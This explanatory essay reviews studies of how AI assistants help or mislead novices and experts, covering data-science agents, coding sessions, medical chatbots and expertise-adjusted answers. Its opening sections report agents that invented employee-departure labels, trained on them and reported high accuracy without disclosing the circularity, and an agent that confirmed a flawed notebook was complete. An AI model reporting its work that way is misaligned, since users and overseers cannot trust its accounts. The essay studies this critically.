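Anyone who simply pasted the instructions into the agent would get a finished-looking notebook with a basic error in it. The error arises in four steps:

1. To learn to predict departures, a model needs examples of employees who left and employees who stayed. The data has none, so the agent makes them up with a rule. For example, it might mark people as having left if they often work after hours and rarely collaborate.
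2. The agent trains a model to predict these invented departures from the same columns of data, such as after-hours work and collaboration.
3. The model learns the agent's rule, because it can see everything that went into it.
4. The agent reports that the model is right about 90 percent of the time or more.

That figure measures only how well the model has copied the agent's rule. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees left, for reasons unrelated to their working hours, and the rule marks 100 people based on their hours. A model that copies the rule perfectly will be 100 percent accurate by the agent's measure, but only about 10 of the 100 people it flags will really have left, no better than picking names at random.

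Data scientists call this *label leakage*, which means that a model's inputs give away the label it should learn to predict. The usual safeguard, testing the model on data it has not seen, doesn't help here because the agent used the same rule to label the test data. A sounder notebook might use data from earlier weeks to predict a label built from later ones. It would also include a warning that the results are not evidence about real departures until the company supplies real records.

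None of the four steps looks absurd by itself. A reader who reaches the accuracy figure can catch the error only if they remember where the examples came from or know enough to be suspicious of a figure that high.

### Experts fell for it too

Of the 15 people who got as far as training a model, 11 had label leakage in their notebooks, and none of the 11 noticed.

Ma and colleagues also graded every notebook for completeness and validity. Validity covered how well the notebook dealt with the missing records, invented plausible examples, avoided leakage and tested the model. They measured understanding by whether people could explain five things about their own work, such as which columns the model used.

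| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a full working model with example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which columns their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Trained a model with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were more complete, by about 15 percentage points on average, while experts' were slightly more valid. The last row suggests that expertise did little to protect people from the main error. Two novices trained models without leakage, but no novice recognised the problem afterwards, so they may have been lucky. The only two people who noticed the circularity or deliberately avoided it were experienced data scientists.

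The experts' understanding scores varied widely around their average. Three of the eight scored zero, so the other five averaged about 82 percent. The experts who understood little had mostly left the work to the agent. One handed everything to three subagents (agents directed by the main one), chose not to look at their intermediate work, and ran out of time before he could review the result. Novices mostly scored low, and none scored above 60 percent.

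Three of the eight experts and five of the 12 novices could not say afterwards whether the data recorded who had left, even though the instructions included this information.

Participants then reviewed a plan and a notebook for a different analysis, this time without AI. It concerned whether employees who used Copilot more also spent more time in meetings and on email. The researchers had planted eight flaws. Fourteen of the 20 participants noticed that the analysis excluded employees who did not use Copilot, which they could learn from the text. But nobody noticed that the write-up left out the main result, that Copilot use had almost no relationship with the other measures. To catch that, they had to compare the write-up with the numbers. Even the experts missed it, though they presumably knew how to read a correlation.

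### Finishing the work or understanding it

The seven people who scored highest on understanding their work completed 30 percent of the notebook on average, while the other eleven whom the researchers could score completed 76 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between groups this small less than 2 percent of the time.

One designer completed the whole notebook but scored zero for understanding. He sent the agent two messages. In the first, he gave the full instructions and asked for a plan. In the second, he asked whether the prototype included everything required. The agent could confirm that all the parts were there, but they could still be wrong. Schwartz made a similar mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real. By contrast, one of the data scientists who recognised the leakage scored 100 percent for understanding and 12.5 percent for completeness.

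Novices who tried hard to understand did not always succeed. Another designer spent the session asking the agent good questions about concepts, but built almost nothing and could not recall the details afterwards. Two other novices read the agent's output closely, one of them line by line, and both ended with validity scores of 38 percent. One of the two said she could not pick out any problems but would keep reading.

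The junior engineer who struggled when the agent produced "a lot of code at once" preferred to give it one step at a time so that she could follow what it was doing. The data scientist with the perfect score for understanding also found it hard to go back into an analysis that AI had built from start to finish, and said he would have known where to look if he had explored the data himself. Long outputs can therefore be hard to work with even for someone with the knowledge to check them.

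Part of the trade-off may come from the scoring. The researchers left out questions about stages a participant never reached, so someone who built very little also had less to explain. The time limit matters too, since an expert given three days could perhaps have both finished the notebook and understood it.

Ma and colleagues' earlier study of a data-science course supports the idea that experts need time to benefit from what they know. Students first did exercises of about 15 minutes each. Those with more technical experience did significantly better than less experienced students when working without AI, but not when working with it. On homework they had about two weeks to finish, each extra point of self-rated technical experience was associated with a grade about 6 points higher, even though everyone had the same AI.

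The short exercises showed no significant gap between more and less experienced students, but the class was too small to prove that AI had closed it. More time might help students who know more, possibly because of how they use AI. In the logs, the more experienced students used it to improve their plans, for example by asking for better charts, while the less experienced mostly used it to get past immediate problems such as error messages.

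How people review an agent's work also seems to matter, though the evidence is weak. Among the students who built websites with an agent for Balepur and colleagues, those who approved changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the test of their own code, compared with 62 percent for those who let changes through by sending the next request. The groups had only seven and six students, and the first group also knew more about web programming to begin with. Students who translated the requirements into technical terms for the agent scored 74 percent, compared with 65 percent for those who pasted them in. Prior knowledge is less likely to explain this difference because the two groups began with nearly the same amount, but many students did both at different times.

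### Confidence, trust and self-rated expertise

Before the task, Ma and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating work to it. Those who trusted it more were much more confident in their finished notebooks (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with how they had used AI. But their notebooks were no more complete or valid, so a participant's confidence was a better guide to their attitude to AI than to the quality of their work.

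Novices also overestimated how closely they would supervise the agent. When asked about their usual work with AI, seven of the 12 described a larger role for people than the researchers observed during the task, and none described a smaller one. Among the eight experts, three overestimated their involvement and five underestimated it. Some of the difference may reflect the unfamiliar task, but people's own accounts are not good evidence that they check the agent's work.

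The study is limited because all 20 people worked for one company and did one task with one agent. Many of the differences between experts and novices are also small enough to be due to chance, and Ma and colleagues present the results as ideas for larger studies to test. Participants rated their own expertise, and a quarter of the questions behind the rating asked how often they used AI for data-science work. An "expert" is therefore someone who reports both knowing the subject and using AI for it, which makes it harder to separate being new to the subject from being new to AI.

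### What 400,000 coding sessions add

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed a much larger set of data, covering about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert by this measure if she knows exactly which rules a Python script for reconciling accounts must follow and spots the case it gets wrong.

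The model also judged whether the session had achieved what the user wanted. To count as a *verified success*, the session also needed firm evidence, such as passing tests, the user's explicit confirmation, or a *commit* (a change saved to the project's history). The researchers compared sessions on similar tasks in the same month and accounted for whether the user worked in software.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
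|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

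"Abandoned" means that the session failed and produced no code. A novice who gives up at least knows that something went wrong, unlike one who hands in a model with label leakage. But the figures show that people who know little can also fail to get any use from a tool that might have helped them. The true difference in people's ability to recover may be larger than the table suggests, because experts who ran into trouble were probably doing harder tasks. Anthropic estimated that their tasks were worth about twice as much as novices' tasks.

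However, work can count as a verified success and still be wrong. The designer's notebook about departing employees might well have qualified, since it was complete and he seemed content with it. A commit is also weak evidence of quality. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. Only 59 percent of the agents' code survived into commits, and it introduced more security flaws than code that people wrote. If novices miss more hidden errors than experts do, some of their verified successes will be undetected failures.

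### Experts get more to read

In these sessions, Claude Code wrote about 600 words for each message from a novice and 3,200 for each message from an expert. This fits poorly with the claim that novices are the ones who get too much output, since experts, who are best able to check it, received over five times as much per message.

Much of the difference seems to come from what experts ask for. When Anthropic compared similar tasks, users and versions of Claude, output rose by only 13 percent with each level of expertise. Experts are four levels above novices, so on a comparable task an expert would receive about 1.63 times as many words (1.13⁴), or about 980 where a novice receives 600.

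Even 1.6 times as much text can reduce an expert's advantage. Suppose errors are equally common in every hundred words and, as in the invented example earlier, experts catch 80 percent of them and novices 20 percent. An expert who reads 1.6 times as much text as a novice misses fewer than half as many errors per message. An expert who reads the full 3,200 words misses a third more than the novice. If experts catch only half of the errors, as the programmers who judged AI-written assertions did, they miss about as many as novices even when the tasks are comparable.

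The calculation assumes that people read all the output, including code and other working text, which they probably don't. Experienced programmers have other ways to keep control. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) drew on 13 observations and a survey of 99 developers with at least three years' professional experience. The developers planned the work, supervised the agents and gave them only a few tasks at a time, but did not always read the code. Someone who has decided how a program should be organised can check, without reading every line, whether the agent followed the plan.

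Novices may find 600 words of unfamiliar code harder to check than an engineer finds 3,200 words, so a lower word count does not mean they had an easy time. The figures do rule out the idea that novices are at risk because AI writes more for them than for other people.

### One transcript, two ratings

The same AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. This creates a problem similar to label leakage, because the evidence for how much a person knew overlaps with the evidence for how well the session went.

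The model's expertise ratings depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. Two people with the same knowledge and the same working program could therefore be rated differently. If one asks Claude to run the tests and they pass, the request makes her look more expert, and the passing tests count as firm evidence of success. If the other tests the program himself after closing the session, his testing counts neither toward his expertise rating nor as evidence of success.

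Corrections can also be a misleading sign of how much a user knows. If Claude misunderstands a request and keeps wrongly correcting the user, its misunderstanding may both cause the session to fail and make the user look like a novice. The bias could also run the other way. An expert who objects to bad code looks more knowledgeable, but the objection counts as a sign that the session is going badly. Anthropic's figures do not show which effect is larger.

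Comparing similar tasks does not remove this overlap. Anthropic checked its ratings against automatic records, such as whether a session changed any code, and the ratings varied with those records as expected. A stronger model also agreed with the ratings in most sessions, but two models that read the same transcript can make the same mistake. It would be better to rate expertise from the user's first message alone or from a separate test, and to judge success by whether the code still worked weeks later.

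The ratings probably do not explain all of the sharp difference between novices and everyone else, because other studies have also linked knowledge to better results with AI. But the figures of 15 percent and 28 to 33 percent are best treated as describing sessions that look inexpert and expert, respectively. They do not show how much a given person would gain by learning the subject.

### Knowledge has to be used

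People catch an error only if they check the part that contains it and recognise that it is wrong. If *c* is the share of the work that a person checks and *k* the share of errors they recognise when they do, the share of all errors they catch is

*d* = *ck*

In an invented example, an expert who would recognise 90 percent of errors but checks only a tenth of the work catches 9 percent of them. A novice who recognises only 20 percent but checks everything catches 20 percent. If the expert checked half the work, they would catch 45 percent. This helps explain how experts who delegated everything and novices who read line by line could end up with the same bad model.

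Knowing the subject makes people more likely to check. In the study of departing employees, four of the eight experts steered the agent's method and challenged its results, and no one else did. Many of the consultants whom GPT-4 misled also had the skills to solve the case but did not use them. Experts who do intervene can make the opposite mistake and reject good advice.

Knowing the subject and checking the work each do little to protect people without the other, and even experts who check can miss problems. Two of the four experts who supervised the agent closely recognised the label leakage. None of the other 16 participants did, although a few of them never got as far as training a model.

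## Would more accurate AI solve the problem?

Novices would have little need to judge AI answers if the answers were nearly always right. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in every 1,000 claims and an expert catches 16, leaving four. If a better model made only two, a novice who caught neither would still have fewer errors than the expert had with the older model. Learning to check work in a new subject can take years, while better models arrive every few months, so waiting for them might do more for novices than any training.

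This argument assumes that people will reach more accurate conclusions if the AI they use is more accurate. For that to happen, they have to give the AI the relevant information and interpret its answer correctly. Medical advice is a good test of both steps, because models do very well on medical exams but patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models advise patients on what care to seek, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32 percent of American adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

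### Ten medical scenarios and three chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might suggest, and the researchers combined these lists to decide which conditions counted as relevant.

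The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through one or two scenarios as if they were the patient, which produced 600 responses per group. They chose a course of action and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. A response counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list.

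The chatbots did not help people choose the right course of action. All four groups did so about 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. People with a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 34 percent of the chatbot users' responses named a relevant condition, about 48 percent of the control group's did.

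This did not seem to lower people's opinion of the chatbots. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend such systems to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answer got lost

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models' answers named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time on average.

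| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model from the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The average drops by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least another 34 from the second to the third.

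The first drop happened partly because people left out relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario pointed to gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all details a doctor would have asked for. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones to pass on.

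The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Another recommended an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

Two people who described very similar symptoms to GPT-4o got opposite advice. Both were working on the scenario about the bleed around the brain and mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the person sent to emergency care had written that the headache came on suddenly.

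That detail matters because a sudden, severe headache is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. But the other symptoms can also indicate meningitis, so lying down in the dark was bad advice even without that detail. The first person could not have known from the advice that one more word could change it.

The second, larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants then named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were correct. Someone choosing from the suggestions at random would have been right about 34 percent of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

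Too much trust in AI cannot be the whole explanation. Interviewed about the study in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, Anne Reinhardt of LMU Munich says that many people quickly trust AI's answers on health because they are easy to get and sound convincing. But if participants had copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned, they would have scored about 69 percent, twice their actual score. They accepted some wrong suggestions, but they also dropped many right ones. One of the researchers, a family doctor, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that people did not always notice or remember the diagnosis when giving their final answer.

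Some participants handled the chatbots well. One held back a symptom and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested, a check that requires no medical training. Another noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered the conversation to the right conclusion. But one person justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### What a better model could fix

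Suppose a newer model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, but people still named one only half as often as the model did. They would be right about 50 percent of the time, roughly the same as the control group without a chatbot.

The model would help much more if it also stopped suggesting the wrong conditions, because it would then matter less which ones people picked. An answer that lists the right condition among wrong ones isn't accurate enough for someone who can't tell which is right. But doctors often have to consider several conditions until a test rules some out, so a chatbot that always gave a single diagnosis could leave out a dangerous condition.

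The models had more room to improve in their advice about what to do. Even with the full scenario, they chose the right course of action only 56.3 percent of the time, so better advice might well have helped their users. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* puts chatbots' accuracy on everyday health questions at nearly 76 percent, so people can't assume the answers are almost always right.

A model's better exam results are a poor sign that its users will do better. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, all about conditions relevant to the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions related to a scenario, while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it got that scenario right.

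Simulated patients were not much better as a guide to how real people would do. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the same chatbots, and it named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. But it did well at this in different scenarios than people did. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend testing with real users before release.

### Old models and pretend patients

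The most obvious objection to Bean and colleagues' study is that they collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now far behind the best available. In *MedMT-Bench* (2026), which tests models on long medical conversations, human graders gave GPT-4o 31.5 percent and GPT-5, on a high reasoning setting, 59.75 percent. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether the people using them would benefit.

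The participants were also not ill. Real patients have more reason to read carefully, and they can answer questions about their symptoms that a written scenario doesn't cover. But pain or fear might make it harder for them to explain themselves or follow a long reply. Unlike patients, participants also had a clear written description of the problem, which they could have copied into the chatbot. It's therefore hard to say whether role-play made the chatbots look better or worse.

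The study's design is a bigger limitation for the question of how novices cope with long answers. Bean and colleagues did not vary the length of the chatbots' replies, so they cannot show that people overlooked the right condition because there was too much to read. They also had no comparison group of doctors, but they cite earlier research in which doctors using a language model diagnosed problems only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. Medical knowledge may therefore narrow the gap in accuracy between a model alone and a person using it, but it does not seem to close it.

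### Newer models and real patients

Trials of newer models with laypeople are scarce, and the published results do not show whether the gap has closed.

A Chinese trial could help answer this. According to the registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short scenarios, guessed the cause and chose a level of care. They then looked for information with either a search engine or a DeepSeek model, v3 or r1, and answered again. Because the researchers recorded people's first guesses, they can count how often the AI corrected a wrong answer and how often it led people to abandon a right one.

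Huazhong University of Science and Technology lists the trial as complete in July 2025, but the entry has no results. The exclusion rules may also complicate the comparison. The researchers excluded people in the AI group if they finished in under six minutes, but excluded people in the search group only if they finished in under three. Talking to a chatbot probably takes longer than searching, but the stricter limit could also remove more of the careless answers from the AI group.

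A Google study in which people asked about their own health had encouraging but limited results. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) adapted Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask for missing details before settling on an answer. In their final experiment, 130 Americans who were not health professionals used this version and the ordinary one in random order, for at least three minutes each. They rated the adapted version as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation.

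Sayres and colleagues did not measure whether people reached more accurate conclusions. The ratings may also partly reflect the adapted version's different layout, which put its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. But the study suggests that people will put up with questions before they get a full answer, which would help with the first of the two losses that Bean and colleagues found.

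The best evidence of progress with real patients comes from a clinic in Boston. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes how 98 patients there talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. In more than half of the cases, the chatbot's suggested diagnoses included the one that doctors eventually confirmed. Doctors watched every conversation live. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), they corrected or added to as many as six conversations but never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance.

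Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at a single hospital and had no comparison group. The patients were also about to see a doctor, who could correct any misunderstanding. The results suggest that a chatbot can gather useful information from people who are actually ill, but they do not show that those people could have judged its suggestions on their own.

Most other recent research includes no users. In July 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scripted messages from four imaginary patients. Each patient began with a short, vague complaint and revealed the worrying details later. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

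One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Later messages showed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. None of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or medication. In a separate example with the same opening message, ChatGPT's reply included a question about major medical conditions, but only at the end of a long response, after advice on fluids, toast and bananas. Someone who felt very sick might have stopped reading by then.

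The models did much better once they had the facts. When patients mentioned a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep instead of getting help, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 cases. Hua and colleagues also instructed the models to ask the most important questions first. None then began with self-care advice, but still only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. The experiment used four hand-picked cases with one run of each, so it shows that newer models can still fail this way, but not how often.

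Other tests also suggest that recent models depend heavily on what they are told. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* found that both models generally diagnosed back pain more accurately from a structured questionnaire than from the patient's main complaint alone. Hua and colleagues also cite Ramaswamy and colleagues' evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised getting care within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent when family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms.

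Those failure rates need some caution. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of a test can affect how often a model appears to fail. Answering a patient who writes two vague sentences is also a different test from answering a researcher who supplies a complete case.

### When accuracy is enough

More capable AI also tends to take on longer work, which can offset some of the benefit of making fewer mistakes. In the earlier 40-claim example, the novice had a 48 percent chance of missing at least one error. If errors become ten times rarer but the output ten times longer, that chance is 47 percent under the formula.

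The novice gets ten times as much work from the AI for the same risk of error. That may be worthwhile if the errors are minor, but it isn't if a single error can ruin the whole result, as a wrong assumption can in a long calculation.

Greater accuracy comes much closer to solving the problem when both the question and the answer are short. Someone who asks how many grams there are in six ounces has no symptoms to leave out and no list of suggestions to choose from. If the AI gets 999 of every 1,000 such questions right, a person who accepts every answer will be wrong about the other one, and would gain almost nothing by learning to check.

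How accurate AI needs to be still depends on the stakes. If ten million people each asked one question, the same error rate would produce 10,000 wrong answers. That might be tolerable for recipes but not for drug doses.

An automatic test can make longer work safe to accept, even if the AI often fails on its first attempt. If the test rejects every wrong program, the AI can keep trying until one passes, and the novice never has to read the failures. Safety then depends on the accuracy of the work that passes the test.

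The test has to cover the errors that matter, and it should not depend on the AI's own assumptions. The agents that invented records of departing employees also tested their models, but against the same invented records. The beginner with the spending program could do better by comparing its total with the one on the bank statement, if the statement gives one. A mismatch would reveal the mistake about refunds even if the beginner understood none of the forty lines.

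## Can answers be fitted to what the reader knows?

Shortening an AI answer gives a novice less to check, but it can also remove the explanation they need to check it. An experienced programmer who reads "net the credits before summing" knows at once what is wrong with the spending program. A beginner has to find out what credits are, what netting them means and which line does the summing, and may give up or make the change without understanding it.

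Word count is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular reader has to take in. An expert reads a technical term as a single chunk, like NASA in Gilchrist's string of letters, while a novice has to look it up and keep its meaning in mind. A beginner may find fewer things they can't check in sixty plain words than in ten technical ones.

### When extra help gets in the way

Teachers face the same difficulty. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews research on teaching methods that reduce the load on learners' working memory. The effect in the title is that methods that work very well for beginners can lose their value with more experienced learners, and even harm them.

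The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a 2010 study by Oksa and colleagues in which people read extracts from Shakespeare's plays with a modern English translation and an explanation built into the text line by line. Novices learned better with these notes, but the advantage reversed for readers who knew more.

A likely reason is that working memory is limited. Beginners without guidance use much of it searching for the next step, and a worked example with every step written out spares them the search. People who know the material have their own method, so the written steps are one more thing to read and reconcile with what they know. A book chapter also called *The Expertise Reversal Effect* attributes the harm to this redundant material.

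The research supports giving beginners and experts different answers, but it measured how well people learned from teaching materials, which are normally correct. Comments on every line of the spending program would help the beginner understand it. They might also convince the beginner that the line about refunds was right, because in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people agree with the AI more often even when it was wrong.

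### An assistant with three kinds of answer

Few researchers have adjusted an AI assistant's answers to what people know and then measured how well those people did. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, tried it with an assistant that answers questions about a business platform for managing customer data. They wrote instructions for each level of user:

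- *Novices* get basic but detailed explanations without advanced jargon, along with step-by-step directions and tables where these help.
- *Experts* get deeper, more specialised knowledge in short, direct answers that can include jargon.
- *Intermediates* get a balance of the two.

The platform covers so many subjects that one person can be an expert in some and a novice in others. The system therefore identified the subject of each question and looked up the person's level in that subject. The researchers had worked out these levels beforehand from each person's job and experience.

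Writing the style instructions was easier than getting the language model to follow them, especially on readability and jargon. In a trial on 150 past questions, the best version of the instructions made answers shorter whenever it was supposed to, but it made them easier or harder to read, as required, only about 76 percent of the time. It was no better at controlling jargon.

Sixteen of the platform's users then took two tests, each with eight questions from public certification exams and a ten-minute limit. They had the standard assistant for one test and the adjusted assistant for the other, and a coin toss decided which came first. Three experts finished without using the assistant, which left 13 people to analyse. The scores cover only the questions on which people used it.

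| | Standard answers | Adjusted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (5 people) | 49% | 56% |
| Intermediates (4 people) | 56% | 51% |
| Experts (4 people) | 68% | 74% |

These differences amount to too few answers to show whether the adjustment helped anyone. Even if all five novices had consulted the assistant on all eight questions, their gain of 7 percentage points would be fewer than three extra correct answers out of 40. The changes for intermediates and experts would each be fewer than two answers out of 32. The comparison also depends on the two tests being equally hard, and the two experts who rated the questions barely agreed on their difficulty until they discussed it.

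People rated the adjusted assistant slightly more helpful but a little harder to understand. Novices thought the standard answers matched their level better (3.6 out of 5) than the answers adjusted for them (3.0). Li and colleagues suspect that the plain answers still contained advanced terms. The extra examples and explanations also made the answers for novices longer, and the adjusted system replied more slowly because it used longer prompts and called the language model more often. The length and the delay may both have been a burden under a time limit.

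The adjusted assistant may have made people think harder. They worked out the answer from its reply 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent, and found the answer stated outright 23 percent of the time, down from 47 percent. But they also guessed 42 percent of the time, up from about 35 percent, so the adjusted replies may just have contained the answer less often.

Four of the novices later compared the two assistants' answers to some of their own questions, without the earlier time limit. They judged the adjusted answer easier to understand in 86 percent of comparisons and more helpful in 79 percent, which would fit 12 and 11 comparisons out of 14. They liked the adjusted answers' examples, directions and reasons for choosing one option over another.

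The researchers had picked questions on which the assistant had been helpful, so these choices show what novices like in a good answer, but not whether plain wording helps them reject a bad one. The exam had a similar limitation, because the researchers had dropped every question that one of them could not answer correctly with the standard assistant's help. They noticed, however, that experts were more likely than the others to recognise and ignore what the assistant had made up.

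### Novices who sounded like experts

Li and colleagues also examined whether a system could infer people's levels from how they write, so that users wouldn't have to report their own. They compared 1,198 past questions from intermediate and expert users. The experts' questions were longer and contained more of the platform's technical terms, and an AI model that judged the writers' expertise rated the experts higher. Novices in the exam study wrote the longest and most technical questions, contrary to Li and colleagues' assumption that novices would write the shortest and plainest.

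| | Average length in words | Technical terms per question | Expertise as judged by AI (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20.1 | 1.97 | 0.67 |
| Intermediates | 9.3 | 1.60 | 0.31 |
| Experts | 10.8 | 1.22 | 0.44 |

The novices copied the exam questions, often word for word, although they were told not to. People who know the platform wrote those questions, so the copies looked like an expert's writing. Li and colleagues think the novices did not know enough to break a question into parts and ask about each one. A system that inferred expertise from wording might have classified them as experts and given them terse answers full of jargon.

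Exams encourage copying, and so do many of the situations in which novices turn to AI. People paste in error messages, homework problems, contracts and hospital letters, which were written by someone who knows more about the subject than they do. For example, the designer who gave his coding agent the full instructions for a data-science test would have sounded to it like a data scientist.

Borrowed wording may also have affected Anthropic's study of coding sessions, in which an AI model rated people's knowledge from their transcripts. If it led the model to rate some novices as experts, the real difference in success between the two groups could be larger than the published one.

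### Asking, guessing and talking down

Asking people about their level avoids this mistake, but their answers can also mislead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that two people with the same job and the same years of experience may know different things. People new to a subject may also not realise how much there is to know. An assistant would probably learn more by asking a concrete question than by asking for a rating. It could ask the beginner whether they have written a loop before, or which line they think adds up the amounts.

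Whether guessing is worthwhile depends on how often the guess is right and how much a wrong one costs. Suppose that, compared with a standard answer, a well-fitted answer raises a person's chance of reaching the right conclusion by *g* and a badly fitted one lowers it by *l*. If the system guesses the level correctly with probability *q*, fitting helps on average when

*q* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

In an invented example where a good fit gained 5 percentage points and a bad one lost 15, the system would have to guess right more than 75 percent of the time for fitting answers to help on average.

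Misjudging a reader's level will often hurt a novice more than an expert. An expert who gets a beginner's answer has to skim past things they know, which is irritating and, as the expertise reversal effect shows, sometimes harmful. A novice who gets an expert's answer may be unable to use it. When a reader's level is unclear, a system should therefore start with plain words.

Plain words can still sound condescending, particularly when a system assumes that a reader new to one subject is new to others. An accountant who has never programmed may need to know what a loop is, but not what a refund is. A half-sentence explanation of a technical term takes an expert a second or two to read. Leaving out an exception because it might confuse a beginner does more damage, since the beginner then can't tell when the answer would be wrong.

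Li and colleagues recommend letting people adjust the answers, for example with a switch for length, because novices seemed to want different things with and without a deadline. But a length switch does not control difficulty, so a beginner in a hurry who chose "short" might get an answer that uses jargon.

### What developers tell their models to do

Most people will never touch such a switch, so the defaults that developers choose matter a lot. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked for responses that were "lucid, succinct, and well-organized". It wanted the model to answer the question directly and then, where appropriate, give its reasons. It also asked for more detail on complicated topics and in step-by-step advice, and less in chat and answers to simple factual questions.

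In one example from that version, a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. The model should estimate about 100 and then list the assumptions behind the number. OpenAI classed giving only the number as a violation, and giving all the working before the number as a minor fault. In another example, a user says they wish they were better at drawing, and the model asks whether they are a beginner or have been drawing for a while.

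OpenAI has since replaced that version, announcing on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update dropped most of the detailed style guidance, and models should now adapt their style to what people prefer. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

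*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several new pages on context in the Model Spec, which tell the model to adjust to what it knows about a person without overgeneralising. Mowshowitz also quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The warning is about people's intentions, but the same objection applies to a model that silently decides how much someone can understand.

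Adapting answers to what people prefer is different from adapting them to what people know. Lim and colleagues found that people liked formats in which they were worse at finding errors. A novice might likewise prefer a confident reply to one that mentions what could be wrong with it.

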